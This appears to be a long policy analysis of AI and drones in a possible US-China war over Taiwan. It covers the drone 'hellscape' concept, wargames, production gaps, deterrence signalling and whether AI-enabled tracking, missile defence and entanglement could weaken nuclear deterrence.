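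Range is the main difficulty for the United States. A drone with a range of 300 kilometres could reach the outer layer from hidden sites all over Taiwan, but one launched from the American island of Guam would have to fly about 2,700 kilometres. Longer-range drones cost more, so the same money buys fewer of them. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) suggested that Washington consider storing shorter-range drones on Taiwan before a war, but warned that Beijing might react badly. Pettyjohn, who worked on both studies, now thinks the hellscape suits Taiwan better than the United States. An American diplomat made a similar case in July 2026, as Blanchard (2026) reported in *Taiwan needs a ‘hornet’s nest’ of drones to deter conflict*.

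American forces are also looking for cheap long-range weapons. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Paparo's command wants Blackbeard, a hypersonic missile meant to deliver 80 per cent of the capability of advanced models at a fraction of the cost. Long-range underwater drones are another candidate, and the Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) used a wargame to explore how they might deter or counter a Chinese attack.

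Taiwan's drones would also have to survive the first days of the war, when China would probably fire thousands of missiles at the island. Pettyjohn and Campbell advise Taiwan's forces to hide, spread out and wait for the ships rather than waste their defences on trying to stop the missiles.

### What calculations and wargames have found

Pettyjohn and Campbell estimated the result of one attack in the outer layer that used 100 drones like Iran's Shahed and 50 Harpoon cruise missiles. They multiplied four probabilities for each weapon.

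| | Attack drone | Cruise missile |
|---|---|---|
| Works properly | 50% | 90% |
| Gets through the defences and hits a ship | 50% | 50% |
| Hits a ship that no other weapon has hit | 50% | 50% |
| Disables or sinks the ship | 20% | 70% |
| Weapons fired | 100 | 50 |
| Ships damaged | 2.5 | 7.9 |

The total is about ten ships. China has more than 140 large warships, not counting its landing ships and civilian vessels, so Taiwan would need many such attacks.

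The probabilities are informed guesses, and because they are multiplied together, an error in one can change the answer a lot. If only a tenth instead of half of the weapons got through, the same attack would damage about two ships. Later attacks might do better than the first because the fleet would be running out of defensive missiles.

The cruise missiles do most of the damage, but the drones are good value. On these figures, it takes 40 drones to damage one ship, which comes to $1.4 million at $35,000 each, a common estimate for a Shahed. It takes about six Harpoons to do the same, and each costs more than a million dollars. Drones with radars would narrow the gap. The drones also help the missiles by forcing the ships' crews to deal with two kinds of attack at once.

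Wargames suggest that an invasion would be a bad gamble for China even without a hellscape. In a 2023 study, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington played out an invasion 24 times. American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces defeated it in most versions, but both sides took heavy losses. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the players quickly ran out of long-range precision weapons. That shortage is a strong argument for cheaper weapons.

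The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* describes US Air Force wargames in which swarms of cheap, networked drones were decisive in defending Taiwan. CNAS, which ran an exercise for its 2024 study, concluded that if war broke out at that time, China would be better placed to use drones than either Taiwan or the United States. The two findings are compatible because a wargame can include drones the United States has not yet built.

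All these games assume that China tries to land an army. Twenty-five experts at Syracuse University planned the attack from Beijing's side instead in August 2025. War on the Rocks' *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China’s Perspective* (2025) suggests that American planners may be misreading China's intentions by focusing on massive landings. China could blockade the island, for example.

*Lights Out?*, a CSIS report, simulated a blockade of Taiwan in which players made decisions, computer models worked out a week of consequences, and the cycle repeated for 20 weeks. The report first calculated what would happen if no ships got through. If Taiwan had replaced coal and nuclear power with renewables and natural gas, electricity output would fall to 20 per cent of normal by the eighth week. Drones that sink landing craft near the beach can't get gas tankers through a blockade, although longer-range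 drone boats might threaten the warships enforcing it.

### Who can build enough drones?

The hellscape plan calls for tens of thousands of drones, and a long war would use up many more. Scharre's *Foreign Affairs* essay *Losing the War of the Future* (2026) compared American drone production unfavourably with Ukraine's. Pettyjohn and Campbell found Taiwan even further behind.

| | Current output or purchases | Plan |
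|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | About 4 million a year | |
| US Army | 50,000 | At least 1 million by 2028 |
| Pentagon as a whole | | 340,000 by 2027 |
| Taiwan | 8,000 to 10,000 small drones a year | 180,000 a year by 2028 |

These totals combine very different kinds of drones. Most Ukrainian drones are small and fly short distances. The Pentagon expects to pay a little over $1 billion for its 340,000 drones, or about $3,000 each. Drones at that price could help defend a Taiwanese beach but could not reach the strait from any American base. A few thousand long-range drones might deter China more than the whole order.

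China publishes no comparable total, but its advantage in manufacturing is clear. Small military drones use technology from the hobby market, which the Chinese company DJI dominates. American manufacturers who avoid DJI charge far more and often still use Chinese components. Ukraine built much of its drone industry on Chinese parts, which Taiwan could not expect to receive during a war with China. Taiwan is trying to build drones without them, and in December 2025 its drone industry agreed with Poland's to build a supply chain outside China.

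Funding is also a problem. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, proposed a special defence budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion), with NT$900 billion for American weapons and only NT$300 billion for Taiwanese ones. Pettyjohn and Campbell want more of the budget to go to local drone makers, partly because American deliveries are slow.

The Pentagon has responded to its own shortage with another reorganization. On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts, including DAWG, under a four-star officer. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that the command should have an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Congress would have to authorize the command, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress does not.

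That deadline falls two months after the PLA's hundredth anniversary, the date by which American intelligence believes Xi Jinping wants his forces ready to invade. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, then the US commander in the Pacific, warned of a threat to Taiwan within six years. Altman (2026), in *‘Davidson Window’ Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong*, reported that Davidson now thinks developments since then could change his projection, but still wants weapons to reach Taiwan before an invasion rather than during one. Being ready to invade does not mean deciding to, so the date is a better guide to how much time planners can count on than to when a war might start.

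### Has the United States lost its old advantage?

Scharre's essay argues that the Pentagon buys drones too slowly. Its larger claim is that drones and AI won't give American forces the lasting lead that the Third Offset was meant to produce, because both technologies come from commercial markets and spread too quickly.

His evidence on drones comes mainly from the war with Iran. The United States carried out more than 13,000 strikes, but Iran still launched over 4,400 drones and 2,200 missiles at countries in the region and hit American bases. Defending against drones was expensive because a Patriot missile costs about $4 million, the price of more than 100 Shahed drones. American forces used roughly half their Patriots and between 50 and 80 per cent of the interceptors for THAAD, another missile defence system. Bases in Japan would need the same interceptors in a war over Taiwan.

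Scharre describes the two countries as essentially level on AI. Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, partly because of distillation. Elbaum (2026) similarly argued in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals need not break into the Pentagon's systems, because they can distil the public models behind them. China's armed forces could therefore soon have models as good as those the Americans used against Iran.

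That leaves adoption, and Scharre worries about the American record there. For example, the US Navy turned a planned combat drone for its aircraft carriers into a refuelling aircraft, which he attributes to a wish to save pilots' jobs. A stealthy combat drone could have greatly extended the carriers' reach, and American forces lack that reach around Taiwan.

Hegseth's January strategy was more optimistic about American advantages. It listed computing power, investment and data from two decades of operations that "no other military can replicate". The computing power is a real advantage, and Scharre also wants to preserve it. The data is less convincing, because those two decades included no battle with a large modern navy. Infobae's *China se enfrentaría a un “paisaje infernal” en una guerra por Taiwán* (2026), a Spanish version of an article in *The Economist*, also suggested that new technologies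 could give the United States an advantage.

Scharre's own examples support a better reply. Ukraine had almost no navy, but it sank 13 Russian ships in two years with drone boats and missiles. If cheap weapons make it dangerous for anyone to bring large ships near a hostile coast, their spread helps Taiwan more than it helps an invader. The United States would lose its old freedom to send carriers close to China, but it could still deter an invasion without better technology than the PLA's. This reply also has limits, because Chinese drones could hunt Taiwan's launchers and would only have to cross the strait to reach them.

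### How China hopes to deter the United States

The PLA already assumes that American forces would fight, so an explicit US promise to defend Taiwan would add little deterrence. According to the National Defense University's *Taming the Hegemon*, the PLA has considered seizing Taiwan before Washington can react, or pressing allies to deny the US use of their bases, but does not trust either approach to work. It therefore has to prepare to fight American forces directly.

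AI would help China find the aircraft and bases that matter most, which fits the PLA's theory of attacking an enemy system at its weak points. Iran has shown how exposed some of these targets are. Its missiles hit five American refuelling aircraft and destroyed an E-3 radar aircraft, leaving the United States with 15 E-3s.

American commanders plan to spread their forces over more and smaller bases. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China's Evolving Counter Intervention Capabilities* (2024) found that Chinese sources acknowledge this could help the forces survive. Image-recognition software might reduce the benefit. If the US Air Force moves its aircraft among 60 airfields and Chinese satellites photograph every field four times a day, analysts have 240 sets of pictures to search before the aircraft move again. Software could search them in minutes and flag only the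 fields that appeared to be in use, though inflatable decoys would fool it some of the time.

Coordinated swarms of cheap drones could then attack those airfields, forcing the defenders to use up their interceptors before larger missiles arrived. Cyberattacks and jamming would meanwhile cut the links that American ships and aircraft use to share sensor data. Even an American president who expects to win may decide not to intervene if it would mean losing dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft.

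Beijing describes these forces as a deterrent against both formal independence for Taiwan and foreign interference. It called its large drills around the island in December 2025 a warning to "external forces". The drills followed what might be the largest US arms sale to Taiwan ever (Leung, 2025, *China stages military drills around Taiwan to warn ‘external forces’*). The usual Chinese word for deterrence, *weishe*, also covers forcing an opponent to do something, which English-speaking strategists call compellence.

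China is partly right to call its forces a deterrent, since the threat of invasion probably does discourage Taiwan from declaring independence. But the same forces could conquer the island, and the better they are at keeping American forces away, the easier that would be. Each side therefore has a reason to build more in response to the other's deterrent.

### The trouble with signalling

A government that wants its military software to deter an enemy faces a dilemma. Satellites and parades don't show how good the software is, and proving it would help the enemy counter it. If the United States proved that its drones recognize destroyers by their radar reflections, China could put reflectors on fishing boats, though its maritime militia would probably use such decoys anyway. If the United States kept the method secret, it might sink more ships in a war but do less to prevent one.

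The dilemma is worse for some capabilities than for others. Green and Long argued in 2020 that a state gains most from revealing a secret weapon when it has substitutes or the opponent can't easily counter it. By that standard, secret access to a Chinese network is a poor candidate for revealing. Ten thousand drones on trucks are a much better one, because China would still have to shoot them down after learning about them.

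A public test would help only to a degree. The US Navy could have a swarm sink an old ship while Chinese satellites watched. That would show the drones can work together and hit a target, but an old ship does not jam their signals, move unpredictably or shoot back. A more realistic test would be more convincing, but it would also give Chinese listening stations more signals to study.

Kane and Chaudhry (2026) wrote in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that the Iran campaign made clear how central AI had become to American warfare. The campaign showed Chinese officers how many targets American forces could hit in a day more convincingly than any exercise could have. But they could not easily tell how much of that speed came from AI and how much from years of planning. The campaign also differed from a war over Taiwan, because Iran had no invasion fleet to defend and much weaker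 air defences than China's. It may even have weakened deterrence in Asia by showing how fast the Americans run out of interceptors.

*Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026), a study of Chinese sources for the US Naval War College, provides the best public evidence on how China reads these signals. In public, China's defence ministry said that supporters of the hellscape should prepare to "burn in hell", and a leading military outlet called the United States a "paper tiger". Many Chinese military experts took the idea more seriously. They respected the use of cheap drones in large numbers and proposed countermeasures such as lasers on ships, better jamming and attacks on American supply lines. Some saw the hellscape partly as a ploy to weaken China's resolve and make it spend money.

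Easton concludes that Chinese authorities probably find the idea disquieting but doubt that the Americans can carry it out. Those doubts are reasonable, since Replicator delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands. The war in Ukraine has already shown that drones can sink warships, so China seems to need evidence of full warehouses and trained crews more than of better software. Taiwan can display its stocks and crews without revealing its code. Partly for this reason, Pettyjohn and Campbell recommend that Taiwan publish an unclassified review of its plans for drone warfare.

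A signal must also reach the person who decides whether to go to war. The National Defense University study warns that China's civilian leaders might in future be more optimistic than their officers that the United States would stay out of the fighting. After Xi's purges, officers may be reluctant to tell him that an American weapon works.

### Project Grant

One of the Pentagon's seven AI projects, Project Grant, is meant to change how the United States practices deterrence. The Department of War memorandum lists it under intelligence rather than warfighting and describes it in one sentence, as a way to transform deterrence from "static postures and speculation to dynamic pressure with interpretable results". An official press release repeated the sentence without further detail. Defense One (2026) took it to mean more dynamic planning of where American forces go. The July deadline for a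 first demonstration has passed, but the Pentagon has not publicly explained how the project works or reported any results.

"Static postures" presumably means forces that stay in roughly the same places, such as a carrier in Japan or bombers on Guam. Planners hope these forces deter China but have no good way to check whether they do, hence the word "speculation". Project Grant might use software to vary what American forces do, track how China reacts and identify which actions make it more cautious.

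Such a system might count the Chinese military aircraft that approach Taiwan each week and search satellite images and intercepted messages for other changes. The United States would fly bombers near the strait in some weeks, chosen at random. If, after 20 weeks, the count averaged 30 aircraft in weeks with bomber flights and 45 in the others, the system would infer that the flights discourage Chinese pressure and recommend more of them.

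That conclusion could easily be wrong. Twenty weeks is a small sample, and bad weather or a Chinese training schedule could explain the difference. China might also notice the experiment and change its behaviour to skew the results. A more serious problem is that the software measures patrols, while Washington mainly wants to prevent an invasion. China has never attempted one, so there are no cases to learn from. An action that reduces patrols this month might still convince Xi that time is running out.

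Constant pressure may also provoke China. A bomber flight that tests China's reaction looks much like one that prepares for an attack, and Chinese commanders would have to allow for an attack. They would probably respond with pressure of their own, as with the December 2025 drills. If the software treated each Chinese response as a reason to increase the pressure, the two sides could keep escalating without either intending to.

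Supporters could reply that predictable forces are easier for China to plan against, and that the United States has varied its deployments for years. In 2020, the US Air Force stopped keeping bombers on Guam continuously and began sending them at irregular intervals. Software that helped commanders see when their own actions were alarming Beijing could make such deployments safer. But the Pentagon would have to count a calmer China as a success, and the word "pressure" suggests that it may have wanted a different result.

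## Could AI weaken nuclear deterrence between the two countries?

Nuclear deterrence between the United States and China depends on each side's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. AI could weaken deterrence by helping to find missiles on trucks and in submarines, which are protected mainly by being hard to locate. The risk is greater for China, which has fewer warheads and noisier submarines. No public evidence suggests that either country could find and destroy nearly all of the other's weapons at once. But Chinese leaders can't be sure that the United States lacks this ability, and their precautions could make a war more dangerous even if the United States never develops it.

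### The two arsenals

The United States had about 3,700 usable warheads in January 2026 and China about 620, according to *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed count of China's launchers, which relies heavily on commercial satellite photographs.

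| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Usable warheads | 3,700 | 620 |
| Of these, on missiles or at bases with operational forces | 1,770 | Perhaps 34 |
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 400 | 475 |
| Missile submarines | 14 | 6 |
| Nuclear-capable bombers | 65 | 20 |

The New START treaty, which limited the warheads that the United States and Russia could deploy, expired in February 2026. A month earlier, Knox warned in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits* (2026) that both countries could double their deployed forces within a few years. The United States could do much of this by taking warheads out of storage, so Chinese planners have to consider the full US stockpile of 3,700 warheads.

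China has more launchers than missiles to put in them. Since March 2020 it has been building 320 silos in three desert fields, along with 30 in the mountains for older liquid-fuelled missiles. The Pentagon says more than 100 of the desert silos probably contain missiles. Kristensen and colleagues found no sign of widespread loading in commercial satellite images, but they could match the Pentagon's warhead total only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the silos.

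The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. Schneider (2026) argues in *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* that the Pentagon has a poor record of judging this growth, and quotes an American general who said in 2025 that China had outpaced every previous estimate. American agencies have also greatly overestimated the growth. In 1984 one projected more than 800 Chinese warheads by 1994, but in 2020 the Pentagon counted only a little over 200.

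China promises not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". A country that keeps this promise can use its weapons only if they survive an attack or it fires them before the attack lands. China is preparing for both. It keeps most warheads in storage, where they are safe from accidents and disloyal officers, and would mount them on missiles in a crisis. It is also building satellites and radars that could detect an attack early enough for China to fire back before the incoming warheads land, known as launch on warning.

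### Finding a missile truck

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 132 truck-mounted launchers for missiles that can reach the continental United States. Analysts know where many of the trucks' garages are. In a crisis the trucks would drive into the mountains, and an attacker would have to track each one until a weapon reached it.

Suppose a truck leaves its garage at dusk. A radar satellite, which can see at night and through cloud, passes over the base. Software compares the new image with older ones, a technique called change detection, and flags fresh tyre marks leading to the road. Meanwhile, a listening satellite picks up a short radio transmission 20 kilometres away. If the truck could have driven that far, the software combines the two reports into one track, as Maven does. It then predicts where the truck will be when the next satellite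 or drone arrives and points that sensor there, which is called cueing. The cycle repeats until a weapon arrives. If the truck enters a tunnel or the next satellite is late, the search starts again over a wider area.

Human analysts used all these methods before AI. But software may be able to examine images of every road in western China between satellite passes, which analysts could not do.

AI could search satellite images quickly and still flag mostly ordinary trucks, because launchers are rare. Suppose the satellites photograph a million trucks, of which 100 are launchers. A model that recognizes 95 per cent of launchers and mistakes one ordinary truck in 1,000 for a launcher would flag 95 launchers and about 1,000 other trucks. Checking these with a second sensor that has unrelated errors, also recognizes 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly confirms one ordinary truck in 100 would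 leave about 90 launchers and ten other trucks. That list would be short enough to attack, but it would omit about ten launchers.

The attacker also has to reach the truck in time. A missile from the United States takes about half an hour to reach China, and by then a truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 30 kilometres of where it started. If a nuclear warhead can wreck a truck three kilometres away, covering the whole circle would take at least 100 warheads. The truck would probably stay on roads, which helps the attacker, and a missile from a nearby submarine would arrive sooner. The best weapon would be one that could change course in flight or a drone already overhead, though China's air defences would try to shoot down the drone.

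### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose China has 100 launchers on the move and the attacker has the same chance of destroying each one, regardless of what happens to the others.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% |
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |

The last column is the chance of destroying one launcher, raised to the hundredth power. Even with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, the attack would probably leave China at least one missile, and one warhead could destroy the centre of a large American city.

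Even a 90 per cent chance of destroying a given launcher is hard to achieve, because the attacker has to find the launcher, keep track of it and hit it, and the weapon has to work. Each of these four steps would need to succeed about 97.4 per cent of the time. If AI raised the chance of finding a launcher from 50 to 90 per cent while each of the other steps stayed at 90 per cent, the expected number of survivors out of 100 launchers would fall from 64 to 34, which is still far too many for a first strike to succeed.

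The launchers' fates would not be independent, because the attacker would use the same software against all of them. Suppose the software works nine times out of ten, and the attack then has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher. One time in ten, China has a countermeasure unfamiliar to the software, such as a new camouflage net, and the attack destroys only half the launchers. On average, the attack destroys about 94 per cent. If each launcher's fate were independent, that average would give a 0.2 per cent chance of destroying all 100 launchers. With the shared failure, that chance is 33 per cent, but there is also a 10 per cent chance that about 50 launchers survive.

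The two governments would probably worry about opposite ends of this range. An American president would be very unlikely to attack with a one-in-ten risk of losing dozens of cities. But a Chinese leader facing a one-in-three chance of losing every launcher might not trust the president to be so cautious.

China could also fear a capability that does not exist. The United States keeps its tracking software secret, and even American officers would have to guess how well it works, because nobody can rehearse an attack on 100 real launchers. Washington has no convincing way to prove that it lacks the capability. Chinese planners would also remember that the US Navy trailed Soviet missile submarines in the Cold War much more successfully than Moscow realized. Soviet commanders learned how exposed their submarines were partly from John Walker, an American sailor who spied for them. China would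 have reason to assume that American tracking works well, because overestimating it wastes money but underestimating it could leave China without a deterrent.

### Listening for submarines

Submarines are the usual answer to this problem, but China's don't yet solve it very well. By one estimate, the first boats of its current class were about 100 times as loud as the quietest American and Russian missile submarines, though later boats are probably quieter. Their missiles can't reach the continental United States from the South China Sea, where China bases the submarines. To hit even the American northwest, the submarines would probably have to sail to the Bohai Sea, an enclosed gulf near Beijing.

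In a war, China would therefore probably keep the submarines in protected waters near home, where its ships and aircraft could drive off enemy submarines. Western officials have said privately that the United States, Japan, Australia and Britain already try to track the Chinese submarines. Finding them sometimes takes no advanced technology. On 8 March 2026, Kristensen and colleagues could see all six in commercial satellite images, four at their base and two at a shipyard.

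AI could help find submarines by their sound. Their pumps and propellers make faint, steady tones, which microphones on the seabed or towed behind a ship can record. Software trained on earlier recordings might recognize a tone that a human operator would miss. It might also estimate where the sound came from by comparing when it reached several microphones. A patrol aircraft could then search a much smaller area.

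The PLA also wants ways to detect undersea targets, and Probasco and colleagues found many requests for them in its procurement documents. Some units asked for AI that would identify submarines from sonar data, make weak sonar signals clearer or help torpedoes home in on a target. Others wanted three-dimensional images of small underwater objects, built from several sensors' data. The PLA also asked for software to predict tides, currents and waves and to learn the normal pattern of shipping, which would make an unusual signal easier to notice.

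These requests don't show that China can find American missile submarines, or even that it is mainly looking for them. The American attack submarines that would sink an invasion fleet off Taiwan are a more urgent problem for the PLA, and they would be much closer to its sensors. The missile submarines can stay far out in the Pacific because their missiles have a range of more than 12,000 kilometres. They carry about 970 deployed warheads, more than China's whole arsenal.

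The physics of the ocean also limits how well AI can find submarines, because AI can separate a weak signal from noise but can't recover one that never reached the sensor. Layers of water at different temperatures bend sound and leave zones where a microphone picks up little, while waves, whales and merchant ships add noise. Magnetic detectors avoid these problems but have a very short range, because a submarine's magnetic signal falls to an eighth when the distance doubles.

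Experts disagree about how long these limits will protect submarines. Researchers at the Australian National University judged in 2020 that new sensors would probably make the oceans transparent by the 2050s, even with better submarine countermeasures. The American naval specialist Owen Cote argued in 2019 that American missile submarines would stay very hard to find, but that noise and geography left Chinese ones exposed. Both forecasts can be right, since Cote was writing about a much nearer future. For the next decade or so, AI seems more likely to widen the American advantage at sea than to remove it.

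### What helps the side that hides

The record of hunting mobile missiles is poor. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew well over a thousand missions against Iraq's Scud launchers but had no confirmed kills of mobile launchers. Sensors have improved enormously since then, so the 2026 war with Iran is a better test. Even with Maven, American forces could not stop Iran from launching missiles across the region. Many of those launches came before the Americans had time to find the launchers, but a first strike meant to disarm a nuclear power would have to destroy every nuclear missile at once. China is also about six times the size of Iran, which leaves more territory to search.

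China has spent decades digging tunnels for its missile forces. Kristensen and colleagues believe that even a large nuclear power could not destroy all the missiles in these tunnels. An attacker might block the entrances it knew about, but it would have to find them all.

Above ground, decoys force the attacker to spread its weapons. Three convincing decoys for each of 100 launchers would give it 400 targets. A cheap inflatable might fool a camera, but to fool several kinds of sensor, a decoy would also need the right radar reflection, engine heat and radio traffic. Jamming can blind a radar satellite for a while, but the other side can infer from it that something nearby may be worth hiding.

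AI could help with all of this. Software could predict when every known satellite will pass and plan a route that keeps a truck under cover at those times. It could generate realistic radio traffic for convoys that don't exist. It could also test thousands of camouflage patterns against the kind of image-recognition model the enemy probably uses. Edward Geist of RAND argued in a 2023 book that AI may help such deception more than it helps the search.

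A country hiding its nuclear weapons has an advantage over an attacker because only a few of them need to survive. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, writing in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025, doubted that AI would soon undermine nuclear deterrence, partly because an attacker would need nearly perfect results from a system it could not fully test. That seems right for now, but it is less reassuring over 20 years, because China would have to anticipate every important change in how the United States tracks its weapons.

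Going on alert could also expose China's forces. China keeps most of its warheads in storage, so it would have to move hundreds of them by road and rail to arm the launchers hidden in its mountains. This movement would differ from the peacetime routine that change-detection software learns, so China's forces may be easiest to track when it most wants to hide them. China could avoid this by keeping more warheads on missiles all the time, but that would raise the risk of accident or unauthorized use.

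### Missile defence makes small numbers matter

A missile defence too small to stop China's whole force might still stop the missiles that survived an American first strike. The existing American system has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California. Suppose ten Chinese missiles survive, each with one warhead, and the United States fires four interceptors at each. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of success, a little below the system's record in scripted tests, there is about a 52 per cent chance that no warhead gets through. If 34 missiles survive, there are enough interceptors to engage only 11 of them, and about 24 warheads get through.

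Better tracking and better defences therefore make each other more threatening. A Chinese planner who could accept ten surviving missiles without defences may want 40 or 50 with them. The calculation overstates how well the defence would perform, because real missiles would carry decoys and the interceptors might fail for a shared reason, just as tracking software might.

The existing US missile defense system was not meant to stop a Chinese attack. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a much larger one, later called Golden Dome, to defend against major powers as well as smaller ones such as North Korea. It would include interceptors in orbit, which could hit missiles soon after launch. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that month that a set of orbital interceptors able to stop only one or two North Korean missiles could cost $161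 billion to $542 billion over 20 years.

Missile defence from orbit is expensive because nearly all of the interceptors would be over the wrong part of the Earth when an enemy fired. A panel of the American Physical Society estimated in 2025 that stopping ten solid-fuelled missiles launched close together could take about 16,000 interceptors. AI might help to track the missiles and choose which interceptors to fire, but nearly all of the interceptors would still be too far away to reach them.

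China has reason to respond to Golden Dome even if it doubts the system will work. Silos and warheads take many years to build, so Chinese planners have to allow for what the United States might have in the 2040s. They were working on ways around missile defences long before 2025. In July 2021 China tested a weapon that went into orbit, flew about 40,000 kilometres and released a glider that came close to its target. Such a weapon could approach the United States from a direction that US radars cover less well.

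### More warning, or more false alarms?

China's growing early-warning system gives it another way to protect its missiles. The Pentagon believes that China had about five early-warning satellites in early 2025. These satellites can reportedly detect an intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch and get an alert to a command centre within three or four minutes. Large ground-based radars would then check the alert. If the missile took half an hour to arrive, Chinese leaders might have 20 minutes or more to decide how to respond, but they would have much less time if it came from a nearby submarine.

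The PLA also practises firing quickly. In a November 2021 exercise, officers told a missile battalion that an enemy strike would destroy it in five minutes. Its commander launched his missiles on the spot instead of trying to escape. The published account did not give the battalion's role, so the missiles may have been conventional. Kristensen and colleagues caution that rapid-launch drills and warning satellites don't prove that China has adopted launch on warning. China might only want to disperse its forces quickly. The United States and Russia have long prepared to launch on warning, and both insist that this is stabilizing.

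AI could give leaders useful extra minutes to assess a missile launch by recognizing the missile's exhaust sooner, predicting its target and comparing reports from several sensors. It could also prevent some false alarms. In 1983, Soviet warning satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false, partly because it showed only five missiles and he expected a real attack to involve many more. Software could check in a second whether the number of missiles detected is plausible for a real attack.

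Even an accurate system will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are very rare. Suppose the chance of an American attack on a tense night is one in 10,000, and a satellite system detects 99 per cent of attacks but gives a false alarm on one night in 1,000. If the system reports missiles, the chance that the attack is real is only about 9 per cent. If a radar system with the same error rates independently confirms the report, the chance rises to about 99 per cent. The United States and Russia require confirmation from two different kinds of sensor for this reason, and China seems to be building the same kind of system.

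The second check is valuable only if it fails for different reasons from the first. A single AI model that interpreted both the satellite and radar data could make the same mistake about both. Two separate models might also share a fault if they were trained on the same simulated attacks. Simulation is hard to avoid because nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack.

As far as outsiders can tell, militaries have so far kept AI out of the most dangerous parts of nuclear command and control. Kristensen and Korda report a general assumption that nuclear-armed states use it mainly for maintenance, training and routine monitoring. The US and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their agreement leaves room for AI to help produce the warnings those people receive. If leaders trusted these warnings too readily, a person could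 make the final decision based on a machine's mistake.

### When a conventional attack hits nuclear forces

Many of the sensors, networks and missiles that the two sides would attack in a war over Taiwan also serve nuclear forces, an overlap specialists call entanglement. Nuclear war may be more likely to start through entanglement than through a planned first strike, because neither side would have to want a nuclear war.

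The clearest case is the DF-26, a Chinese missile with a range of about 4,000 kilometres that can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. China has about 300 launchers for it and perhaps 100 nuclear warheads. American forces would have strong reason to destroy these launchers, since the missiles can reach Guam and ships at sea. Image-recognition software may be able to identify a DF-26 launcher, but it can't determine whether the missile's warhead is nuclear. If about a third of the launchers have a nuclear role and the Americans destroy 30 at random, they will probably hit about ten nuclear ones.

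Chinese commanders would then see the United States using AI to find nuclear missiles and destroy them one after another. They could not tell whether the Americans meant to stop at the DF-26. The same satellites and software would help target the trucks that carry intercontinental missiles. Despite China's public pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, some Chinese officials have said privately that it might do so if conventional weapons struck its nuclear forces. The United States could also mistake a conventional DF-26 launch for a nuclear one.

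In space, the danger is greater for the United States. Its early-warning satellites would detect Chinese missiles fired at Guam or Japan, so the PLA would have reason to blind them in a conventional war. The same satellites would give Washington its first warning of a nuclear attack. Probasco and colleagues found PLA requests for algorithms to work out a satellite's orbit and orientation, detect when it changes course and observe satellites in high orbits from lower ones. Most American early-warning satellites are in high orbits, but the requests did not name them, and some were so short that the researchers could not tell whether the "algorithms" used AI at all. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object a sensor is trying to detect, so it does not necessarily imply an attack. However, China has shown that it can destroy satellites as well as observe them, by destroying one of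 its own in a test.

Modern command networks make entanglement worse. Fujimoto and Benz note that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces includes connecting nuclear command and control to the shared network. This could give a president better information during an attack, but Chinese hackers looking for the position of an American tanker might also enter a system that carries nuclear orders. American officials who found them would have to decide whether they were spying or preparing to block retaliation, and the code might look much the same in both cases.

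Leaders evidently don't treat every attack on a nuclear-capable weapon as the start of a nuclear war. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and both countries deliberately kept the fighting conventional. Ukrainian drones damaged several of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers the same year, and Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. But the attacks on the bombers left most of Russia's deterrent untouched. A long American campaign against Chinese launchers, radars and command posts could threaten a much larger share of China's nuclear force, which is much smaller than Russia's.

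### How much of China's build-up comes from these fears?

Chinese leaders have not published their reasons for building so many silos. Kristensen and colleagues doubt there was a single cause. They list protecting the missiles from a first strike, overcoming missile defences, balancing mobile missiles with ones in silos, keeping up with other countries' arsenals and gaining prestige. Fear of a first strike explains some parts of the build-up much better than others.

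| What China is building | Fear of a first strike | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 350 silos | Too many targets for an easy attack, and missiles that can launch quickly | Missile defences, prestige |
| Early-warning satellites and radars | Time to launch before an attack lands | A future Chinese missile defence |
| Quieter submarines | Harder to track | Replacing old technology |
| Low-yield warheads, which the Pentagon thinks China probably wants | Little connection | Limited nuclear strikes in a regional war |

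China's silos make sense as a hedge against better tracking of its mobile launchers. Silos are easy to locate without AI, so AI adds little to an attack on them. A US attack on all of China's silos, old and new, with two warheads for each, would require more than 700 warheads, over half of those now on American missiles. The warheads would also have to arrive before China launched its missiles.

AI probably had little to do with the decision to build them. Construction began in March 2020, when Maven was still a fairly new tool for sorting drone video, and the planning must have started earlier. China's warhead total grew more slowly in 2024 and 2025, while AI improved very quickly. That slowdown is weak evidence, because a plutonium shortage or factory problems could also explain it. Chinese worries about American satellites, accurate conventional missiles and missile defences are much older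 than the current AI boom, and AI adds to them.

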